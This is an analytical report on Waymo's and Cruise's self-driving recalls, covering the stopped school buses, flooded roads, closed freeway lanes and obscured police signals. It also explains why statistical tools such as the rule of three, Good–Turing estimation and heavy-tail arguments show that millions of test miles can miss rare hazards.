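Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December for a recall of 3,067 systems. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A car that was correctly waiting for a stopped school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and start moving to clear the road while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

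This feature already existed, but Waymo writes that the behaviour "only manifested" with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

A change to prediction can make a car pass a bus even if the planner stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gives staying still a penalty of 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the car is blocking the bus, and gives passing the bus a penalty of 6. With the old prediction, *p* is 0.3, so the penalty for staying is 3 and the car waits. With the new one, *p* is 0.7, so the penalty for staying is 7 and the car passes the bus. The planner had this weakness before the change, but it did no harm as long as *p* stayed below 0.6.

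Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In the example, this would mean forbidding the car to pass, whatever the value of *p*. This fix is more robust than returning to the old prediction method, because it would still work after the next change to prediction.

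### How much the August update explains

The dates support Waymo's account. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's first known case came on 22 September. This may be the Atlanta case, although Waymo writes that the car slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA that it stopped. The 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the fault all date from 25 September to 14 November. Cruise's collision with the articulated bus also came within weeks of a new release.

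But the August update can't explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in that city since May, so at least one happened before the update was released. By 5 December, the Austin and Atlanta school districts together knew of 26 cases, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo counted 12, fewer than half as many, but it included only citations and may have left out cases with the same cause.

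The update very probably added one way of passing a school bus illegally to a system that already had others. According to the recall form, Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing stopped school buses, which implies that the earlier rate was not zero. The November software described in the form also included other improvements around school buses, so Waymo evidently saw other weaknesses there.

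### Violations after the remedy

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally. Comparing the fleet with human drivers is reasonable for estimating risk, but the legal standard is stricter. Every state requires drivers to stop, and a fleet that does better than the average driver may still pass some buses illegally.

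Austin's school district told CBS News that its 20th citation came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after the update. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, since the installation took almost two weeks.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives totals of 23 school-bus incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026, six more in all than on 5 December. If the Austin district recorded each case promptly, the pace there had dropped from a little over one a week to about one every two weeks of school. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the remedy fixed only part of the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates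 accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. The district repeated the request in January, so Waymo had evidently not agreed. Stopping during those hours would have taken away a large part of the company's working day, but it would also have protected children from faults that nobody had yet found.

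In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy.

Most of the violations could have come after the repair even if it had halved their rate, because the faulty release was on the road for about two months and the query came almost a year after the repair. If violations had fallen from two a week to one, there would have been about 18 before the repair and 36 in the school weeks after it. Calculating the real rate requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA asked for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but no answer is public.

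Halving the rate would still be a poor result for a recall. Either the old fault survived the repair, or the remaining cars failed because of other faults that the repair never addressed. NHTSA intends to find out which, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. In its earlier letter, the agency also asked about the remote assistance staff, who help cars from a distance, and the criteria they or the software use to let a car pass a stopped bus. If a remote worker can release a waiting car, a software rule that makes it wait may not prevent that worker's mistakes.

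Waymo responded to news of the query by saying that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation. The statement also implies that citations continued for about four months after the November 2025 software remedy, which suggests that a later change was what helped.

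The failure of the school bus repair showed quickly because Waymo's cars encounter school buses often, thousands of times a week according to Peña. A failed repair for the towed pickup or the utility pole in Phoenix could go unnoticed for years.

### Floodwater on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in.

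Waymo says the defect in recall 26E-026 is that, on "higher speed roadways", its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that could be too deeply flooded. The error was therefore in how the cars responded to the water, not in how they detected it. At 40 mph, a car braking hard on a good dry surface needs a little over 20 metres to stop, and more in heavy rain. Waymo doesn't mention the cars having too little distance to stop.

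It gives no cause either. The restriction to faster roads is a clue, because a car that stops dead in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A planner that weighs this danger against uncertain water might settle on driving through slowly, which would be sensible for a puddle. But lidar can at best measure where the surface of the water is, so the car would have to infer the depth, for instance from the height of the road in its map. (Nothing in the recall report shows how Waymo's software judges depth.)

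On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not change the software's judgement. The recall covers 3,791 systems, which Waymo distinguishes from unaffected ones by the date of this restriction, not by software version. A car could therefore leave the recalled group without any change to the software that would have driven it into the water.

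Waymo applied this restriction to its whole fleet within hours, without having to write and validate new driving software. The restriction also protects a car whose software misjudges water. But it only works if someone knows in advance where the floods will be, so it can miss floods that a weather forecast won't predict, such as one from a burst water main.

Some evidence suggests that the restriction was not enough. In May, Waymo went further and paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News does not say when the cars entered those streets. If it was after 20 April, either the controls failed to keep them out or the floods were on slower streets, which the recall did not cover.

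In its recall report, Waymo wrote that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA acknowledged the recall, noting "Remedy Not Supplied", and required an amended report. It is unclear whether the final remedy followed. Seven months after the incident, there was no public sign that the cars would stop for floodwater. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, from November 2026, mentions the flood but not a finished repair, though this is weak evidence because Waymo can change its software without press coverage.

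### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Construction and police activity on freeways both caused trouble within a year. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, had said both can be different on freeways.

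NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June 2026, covers 3,871 systems and describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

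Elliot Slade told CBS News that the Waymo he and his fiancée were riding in that month sped up among the construction signs, with police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo gives two reasons for the events: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It is easy to imagine how the cones could fail to stop a car. Cones on a fast road often stand more than ten metres apart, which leaves plenty of room for a car two metres wide. A person sees a row of cones as a barrier. Software that treats each cone only as an object to avoid would find free space between them, and if a lorry were drifting over from the other side, that space would look like the safest place to go. (This is an illustration, and Waymo does not say what the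 other hazards were.)

Waymo describes the remedy in an amended version of the form, dated 2 July and filed with NHTSA. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a zone. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed a month later, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

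This repair was broader than the one for school buses because it addressed both stated causes and added a fallback, slowing any car that entered a zone by mistake to reduce the harm it could do. It still did not keep cars out of the zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's account of the November filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) also gives a total of eleven, and adds that Waymo had narrowed its operational design domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures three days before the last three incidents.

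| Waymo's measure in 2026 | Next published incidents |
|---|---|
| From 20 April: freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures | 18 May: seven cars enter closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June: new software, with operational changes | 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents |
| 6 November: less exposure to freeway closures | 9 November: three incidents |

The filings list 13 events in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. These counts are not enough to show that the June remedy had no effect. Several cars with the same software may drive into the same closure one after another, as two Waymos hit the same pickup in Phoenix, so the number of cars can overstate the number of separate failures. The fleet had also grown, and neither count comes with the number of freeway miles driven. The lack of published incidents from July to September might mean that the software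 worked for a while, or only that Waymo was returning to freeways gradually.

The autumn incidents show that the remedy was not sufficient. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it. The cause could be a new fault, or the old one in a scene that the June software still interpreted incorrectly. The difference matters to Waymo's engineers, but people working in the closed lanes are at risk either way.

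### California's ban

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. It called these an imminent hazard to public safety and cited two incidents, dated in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

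The second incident exposes a limit of the June remedy. Waymo had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The reports of the Interstate 280 incident do not mention construction, so this improvement may not have applied. Waymo had connected the repair to the setting of the May events, where police had chased Slade's car, but police also stop traffic on ordinary stretches of freeway.

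The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo has demonstrated effective corrections, which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), means showing that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is a tougher test than the one in a federal recall, because California requires the evidence before the cars can return to freeways. NHTSA lets a manufacturer install its remedy and resume driving, and may examine later whether the remedy worked, as it is now doing with the school buses.

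Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed recall 26E-086. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on the software remedy.

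For now, the remedy is again a narrower ODD. Staying off freeways should be much more reliable than the restriction of 6 November, because Waymo can locate every freeway in advance but not every traffic cone. Routes are longer and rides more expensive as a result. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company may continue testing on freeways outside California with human safety drivers, who can intervene if the next version of the software also misreads a closure.

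### The officer out of sight

Waymo filed another recall, 26E-087, the same day, also for 4,488 vehicles. According to AutoSpies, on 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

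As with the school buses, the car first stopped correctly and then set off too soon. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the car, so the software has to retain it until the officer gives another. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November.

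## Why test miles had not revealed the faults

By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven more than ten million miles without a human driver and made over a million passenger trips, according to Waymo's statement on the towed pickup. The software could still misjudge a towed vehicle, and three months later a car drove into a utility pole. A dangerous fault can easily go undetected over that many miles, as simple arithmetic shows.

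### What ten million miles can rule out

If a fleet meets a hazard at random, on average *r* times per mile, the chance of not meeting it in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an encounter, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that not seeing a side effect does not prove the treatment harmless.

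If a hazard does not appear in ten million miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on its frequency is once in 3.3 million miles. A hazard of exactly that frequency has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing over that distance, and rarer hazards are more likely to be missed.

| Hazard met on average once in | Chance of not meeting it in 10 million miles | Average time between encounters at 2 million miles a week |
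|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.005% | 3.5 days |
| 3.3 million miles | 5% | 12 days |
| 20 million miles | 61% | 10 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 90% | 50 weeks |
| 1 billion miles | 99% | Almost 10 years |

The weekly mileage comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the school bus investigation. A hazard met on average once every 20 million miles would probably not have appeared by February 2024, but at the 2025 pace it would appear about five times a year, even if neither the software nor the roads got worse. NHTSA also writes that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The chance of driving that far without meeting such a hazard is below 1 per cent.

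Ten million miles is also a high estimate for *n*. The miles cover several software releases, and if a new release introduces a fault, only the miles driven since that release count as tests for it. Road conditions also change, and Peter Popov, who studies the statistics of driving safety, argues that a single failure rate per mile ignores those changes and can make predictions too optimistic.

The car hit the pole while pulling over, so the number of stops matters more than the number of miles. A million trips involve about two million stops, one to pick up the passenger and one to drop them off. Suppose that one stop in 10,000 was beside a pole in an alley without a kerb (an invented share). The cars would have made 200 such stops. If none had ended in a collision, the upper bound would be 3/200, or 1.5 per cent per stop. Ten million miles without hitting a pole could therefore be consistent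 with a collision at one in every 67 stops of this kind.

### One pickup, two cars and the same software

The fleet came across only one such tow in about ten million miles, but two cars hit the truck about two minutes apart, so counting the collisions separately gives a misleading rate of one per five million miles. If the collisions had been unrelated, they would have been very unlikely to happen so close together. For example, 200 Waymos averaging 20 mph would together cover about 133 miles in two minutes. At one collision per five million miles, the chance of another in that time would be about 1 in 37,500.

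A single encounter in ten million miles is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from once in 1.8 million miles to once in almost 400 million. RAND, a research organisation, puts American driving at nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 8 billion a day. If Phoenix is typical, drivers somewhere in the country would meet such a tow about 20 times a day even at the lowest rate in the interval. Waymo, which was counting per mile driven, could therefore be right that such encounters are "exceptionally rare", and The Autopian's editor, who was thinking of all roads, could also be right that they happen every day.

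The second collision is evidence about the software. If 100 people drive past an odd object, each with a separate 1 per cent chance of hitting it, there will be one collision on average, and more than four are very unlikely. If 100 cars with identical software pass it instead, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the software cannot handle the object, the average is still one collision, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 100. Real cars approach from different angles and at different speeds, so they would not all fail together, but collisions would still come in clusters.

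In Junko Yoshida's article *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the pole crash, discusses power cuts that put out all the traffic lights. If 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, he points out, 20 cars are in trouble at the same time. Waymo's cars later did fail in clusters, when several drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day in April 2026 and again in May.

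Shared software also allows one good update to repair every car, whereas a person who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But until the update arrives, a larger fleet is more likely to meet the hazard. Waymo needed 32 days to update all its cars after the pickup collisions. A fleet driving two million miles a week covers about nine million miles in that time. If all its cars keep the old software until the end, it has a 37 per cent chance of meeting a hazard that occurs on average once in 20 million miles. For a fleet a tenth of the size, the chance is under 5 per cent. A repair time that was tolerable in 2023 may therefore be too long for a larger fleet a few years later, unless the company restricts where its cars drive until they are updated.

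### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three applies only to a hazard that someone has already named. To estimate how often new kinds of event will occur, statisticians use a method that *Good–Turing frequency estimation* traces to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. The method estimates the probability that the next event will be of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events observed.

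Suppose a fleet has logged 200 odd events:

| Kind of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Furniture or other debris in the lane | 90 |
| Animal on the road | 60 |
| Vehicle on the wrong side of the road | 40 |
| Ten further kinds, among them a pickup towed at an angle | 1 each |

Ten kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 10/200, or 5 per cent. This is the share of events in the log that would count as new if each were compared with the other 199, because only those ten have no other event of their kind.

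The estimate is rough when the log is short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at worst about 0.61/*n* for *n* events. With 200 events, the typical error can be as large as 5.5 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. With 20,000 events, that limit falls to about half a point.

The estimate also depends on how engineers count events. If they log the second pickup collision separately, that kind of event appears twice rather than once, and the estimate falls to 9/201, or 4.5 per cent, although they have learned nothing about other hazards. If they group all ten odd kinds under broad headings such as "vehicle in an unusual position", each containing several events, the estimate drops to zero.

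In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sensibly suggest counting a failure as new if the existing repairs would not have dealt with it. A caravan swaying behind a car would then be a new kind of failure only if the repair for the pickup did not cover it. Repeatedly checking the estimate and stopping testing at a favourable moment invalidates the usual guarantees, but their upper bound remains valid however often the developer checks. They tested it on records of AI coding agents, not on cars. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations for which a machine-learning system has some data but too little to be reliable.

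There seems to be no published application of Good–Turing itself to automated driving. The closest work, *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), estimates how many recorded traffic scenes a developer needs before every type of scene has probably appeared at least once. It treats the problem like collecting a full set of football stickers, with one hypothetical sticker that nobody has found yet. If the missing type makes up one scene in 1,000 and the known types are all more common, the developer needs about 3,000 scenes for 95 per cent confidence in the paper's simulations, which matches the rule of three.

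*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. The method required about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories and about 35,800 with 253, because the finer sorting created many rare categories. The training set of 9,841 scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 253.

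Both calculations assume independent samples. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Similarly, ten million miles driven mostly on streets with kerbs are unlikely to reveal what happens when a car pulls over in an alley.

### The heavy tail

Some developers hoped that enough driving would expose nearly all the dangerous surprises. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two imaginary worlds to show why this may fail. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles.

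| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The test fleet meets about 1,000 surprises in either world. If there are only 100 kinds, the surprises soon repeat, and repairing them improves safety. If there are 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise is new, so repairing all of them still leaves about 99,000 kinds and hardly improves safety. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not be enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) extends the argument to the standard ISO 21448, under which the search for unknown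 hazards might become too expensive before it finds enough of them.

Whether real traffic has such a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the term in his slides. The Good–Turing estimate would easily distinguish his two scenarios, because after a billion miles it would be close to zero with 100 kinds and close to 100 per cent with 100,000.

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, proposes a simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. It counts only gaps in the requirements or in the developers' knowledge of the world, not ordinary software bugs. A developer would deploy once the rate was acceptably low. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo suggest a similar indicator. Waymo presumably has the data to calculate the rate, but an outsider without that data can't tell which of Koopman's worlds the fleet is driving in.

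The situations with the pickup and the pole each came up once, as one would expect from a heavy tail of rare events. But the fleet repeatedly encountered the problem with gates and chains, which led to sixteen collisions, and the delay was in repairing it.

In the later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things, which makes their number practically infinite. He therefore places more hope in remote staff who help a car when it is uncertain than in collecting every case. But the car first has to detect that it needs help, and he concedes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations. The Phoenix cars probably had nothing to trigger a request for help, since one kind of error apparently made a blocked lane look free and the other made a pole look nearly harmless.

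### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Developers can test rare cases without waiting for them to occur on the road, by repeating a dangerous scene thousands of times in simulation or staging it with real vehicles on a closed course. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) concentrates the tests on scenes that occur reasonably often in real traffic and that a stand-in model of the car is likely to handle badly. In its three case studies, this made testing between 255 and 375,000 times faster. At the lower figure, 78,000 miles would be equivalent to 20 million.

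Such gains require a lot of driving data and a stand-in that behaves like the real car. They also apply to manoeuvres that someone has already described, such as another car cutting in. Koopman objects that both simulation and closed courses test only "things you have thought of".

Simulation is seriously limited because someone has to think of a case before it can be tested, but the case can be quite general. Engineers don't have to imagine a pickup with its front wheels turned if the simulation varies the angle of every towed vehicle from 0 to 40 degrees. They do have to decide to vary that angle independently of the tow truck's movements. If the simulated pickup always straightens out behind the truck after a turn, even a million runs won't reveal the problem.

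The number of runs matters too. Cruise reported that in simulations even scenes very similar to its bus collision hardly ever ended in a crash. If one variation in 1,000 ends in a crash, a set of 100 random variations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of catching it requires about 3,000 variations. Simulating that many takes little computing, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cautions that any estimate of the remaining risk must allow for differences between the simulated world and the real one.

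Another approach is to test parts of the system separately and calculate the risk of the whole. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system for motorway traffic jams. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety with road miles alone. In its example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the whole system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

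The reduction in required test miles depends on the failures being independent and on the system having no single point of failure after the sensors. Even if every sensor in the Phoenix collisions detected the pickup and the pole perfectly, the software still had to forecast the pickup's motion correctly and give the pole the correct damage score.

In its statement on the pickup recall, Waymo said it was "rigorously testing, and validating" the repair before it began to install it. Neither that statement nor the report on the pole gives details of the tests. The general account by Favarò and colleagues leaves out the numerical targets. Waymo began installing the pickup repair nine days after the collisions, far too soon to have waited for a similar tow on the road, so it must have relied mainly on simulation, recorded data or a staged tow.

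### A rare object and a common one

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) quotes an early definition in which a corner case involves an unpredictable object in a place where it matters. The towed pickup fits this definition well, but the pole doesn't, because utility poles are predictable objects in American cities. The pole collision was unusual because it combined a pole, an open surface around it and a car pulling over.

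Anyone who had thought of the towed-pickup scenario could have staged it in an afternoon with a tow truck and an old vehicle. Engineers might also have found the fault in driving logs before any collision. A pickup with its wheels turned by only 10 degrees would have stayed inside the turn lane, and Waymos would have passed it safely. But if the fault was a false sideways drift, the software's forecasts would still have been wrong, and engineers could have discovered this by comparing each forecast with the pickup's position a second later.

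An obvious test for the pole fault would have been to have a car pull over beside a pole on an open surface. A foam pole would be safe to hit, but perception might correctly give foam a low damage score, so the test would not show how it scores wood. A simulation could also miss the fault if it bypassed perception by giving the planning software a list of objects with correct scores. The test would need a real pole and a safety driver, or a simulation that runs perception on realistic sensor data.

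Waymo could have checked the damage scores directly without any car pulling over. If its cars passed 20 poles per mile and the perception system gave one pole in 10,000 a low score, they would pass 200 million poles in ten million miles and record 20,000 low scores, perhaps without a collision. Searching the logs for poles with low scores would then have found thousands of examples of a fault that barely showed in the crash statistics. The search would need an independent way to identify poles, such as the map or human labels, in case the perception system had misclassified a pole as something softer. Waymo has not said whether it made such a check before the crash.

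## What the cases share, and whether requirements or data had left them out

This section compares nine recalls, Waymo's eight and Cruise's recall over the articulated bus. For each, the table gives two counts of days, both starting from the first known event. One ends at the first step taken to address the fault, and the other at the date of the recall report.

| Object or situation | Detected, according to the filing? | What the software misjudged | Remedy | Days to first fix | Days to recall |
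|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | Yes, both sections at first | Whether the bus was still moving forward | Software | 2 | 11 |
| Towed pickup | Only implied | Where the pickup would go next | Software | 9 | 64 |
| Utility pole | Implied by the damage score | How harmful it would be to hit the pole | Software and map | 8 (software) | 20 |
| Gates and chains | Apparently, in some manner | The barrier or the right response to it | Software | 704 | 890 |
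| Stopped school bus | Yes | Whether the car was in the way | Software | 44 | 77 |
| Flooded road | Yes | Whether slowing down was enough | Limits on where and when cars drive, software to follow | 0 | 11 |
| Freeway construction zone | Not always | The zone, or its importance next to other hazards | Limits, then software | 9 or more (limits), 66 (software) | 62 |
| Closed freeway lane | Not correctly, by press accounts | Whether the lane was open | Limits, software to follow | 36 | 49 |
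| Officer out of sight | Yes, by press accounts | Whether the signal to stop still applied | Software | About 130 | 195 |

The table uses the date of the original report where another record gives it, as NHTSA's letter does for the pickup. On a website that lists recalls, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025) gives 8 December 2025, and *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) gives 1 May 2026. NHTSA's letter on the construction zones (2026) gives 12 June, so the 17 June mentioned above is probably the date of a later step. The 704 days for gates and chains run to the last of several software updates, and Waymo does not date the earlier ones.

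In most of the cases, the car had apparently detected the relevant object. The clear exceptions occurred on freeways. NHTSA's copy of the construction-zone report records that cars did not recognise ramp closure signs. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes eight taxis that failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles.

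If the training data had a gap in these cases, it usually concerned what an object would do next, how much harm it could cause or how long an instruction stays valid, rather than how to recognise the object. More labelled pictures of pickups and poles would not have filled that gap.

The speed of a repair is a poor guide to what caused the fault. Waymo could keep its cars off flood-prone roads within hours without changing how its software responds to water. A first fix may also fail. Most of the school bus violations under investigation came after the November 2025 update. In three of its four recalls of 2026, Waymo filed the report before the new software was ready or deployed. Outsiders can infer less about the fault from such a report, because the nature of the repair is often the best clue.

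The table is also biased towards the claim that requirements and data had left these situations out, because it includes only cases that ended in a recall. If a requirement led engineers to find a fault before it reached the road, there was nothing to recall, so a list of recalls will make such gaps look more common than they are.

### What "left out" can mean

At least four explanations are possible for each Phoenix crash:

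1. Nobody had written a requirement for the situation.
2. A requirement applied but was too general to test.
3. The training data contained too few examples, or none.
4. A specific requirement existed, and the software or the map did not meet it.

The claim that no requirement or dataset had covered the situation has two parts, that a requirement was missing and that examples were missing. The two often go together, because a company that has written down which examples it needs will notice when they are missing.

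Every collision breaks some general duty to avoid collisions. If that duty counts as a requirement, the software has failed a requirement in every crash, and asking whether the requirements left a case out is pointless. It is more useful to look for the most specific statement that somebody could have tested before the crash.

Three invented requirements could apply to the pickup. The first, "Do not hit other vehicles", covers the scene but gives an engineer nothing to measure. The second, "Forecast every vehicle's position one second ahead to within one metre", is measurable. If the software mistook the pickup's angle for a sideways drift of 3.4 metres per second, as in the earlier example, its forecast would have been off by 3.4 metres and failed the requirement. But testing would reveal this only if the test cases included a vehicle towed at an angle like this. The third, "Meet the same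 limit for vehicles towed at angles of up to 40 degrees", would require someone to find, stage or simulate such a tow.

Software can also pass a test that includes an example exposing a fault if the company averages the errors. Suppose the company requires an average error below 50 centimetres, and the software is 30 centimetres out for each of a million ordinary vehicles. Adding one pickup with an error of 3.4 metres raises the average by about three thousandths of a millimetre, so the software still passes.

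### The pickup

| Explanation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Waymo defines the defect by an unusual combination of a steered axle and a persistent angle | A duty not to hit a vehicle ahead surely applied, and both cars were inside their operational design domain (ODD) |
| Requirement too general | Such a duty mentions neither tows nor angles, and Cruise hit a bus despite a similar rule | Waymo says that each of its requirements has measurable checks, though that account dates from 2025 |
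| Missing examples | The error was in prediction, which developers commonly train on recorded traffic, and ordinary trailers do not stay at an angle | A hand-written model of how cars move could make the same error |
| Unmet requirement | The software failed twice with a large vehicle in the car's own lane | Waymo mentions no specification in the filing |

Missing training examples best explain the pickup collision, probably along with a requirement too general to expose the gap. A component trained on ordinary trailers could reasonably have predicted that the pickup would line up behind the truck towing it.

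Waymo's description of the pickup as "improperly towed" may be a further hint that the requirements left this case out. Engineers who write requirements for following a tow truck might well assume a properly secured load, without anyone deciding to ignore the alternative. This is only a hint, since a company has other reasons to point out that someone else was at fault.

The most serious alternative explanation is a design fault. If the software gave too much weight to the pickup's orientation and too little to its measured motion, that flaw would have existed no matter how many tows Waymo had recorded. Recordings would have helped only if someone had compared the software's predictions with how the towed vehicles then moved. Waymo does not say whether a learned component made the prediction.

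Waymo had little chance to record more tows of this kind in the nine days before the first update, so the timing fits a design fault slightly better than a gap in the data. The second collision provides no further evidence either way.

### How public datasets label a towed vehicle

Several developers have published driving data for researchers, and the labels in these datasets give some idea of what the industry thought worth distinguishing. The Waymo Open Dataset, first released in 2019, sorts the road users in its lidar recordings into vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It has no separate class for trailers and no label for one vehicle towing another. The motion data Waymo added in 2021 for prediction research use the same three types.

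Other datasets divide vehicles into finer classes. nuScenes, also from 2019, has one class for trailers, whether or not anything is pulling them, and another for articulated buses, whose sections the annotators mark separately. Argoverse 2, from the developer Argo AI, also has classes for both. But a pickup on a tow truck is not a trailer, and in nuScenes it would probably count as a moving truck, just like a pickup that someone is driving.

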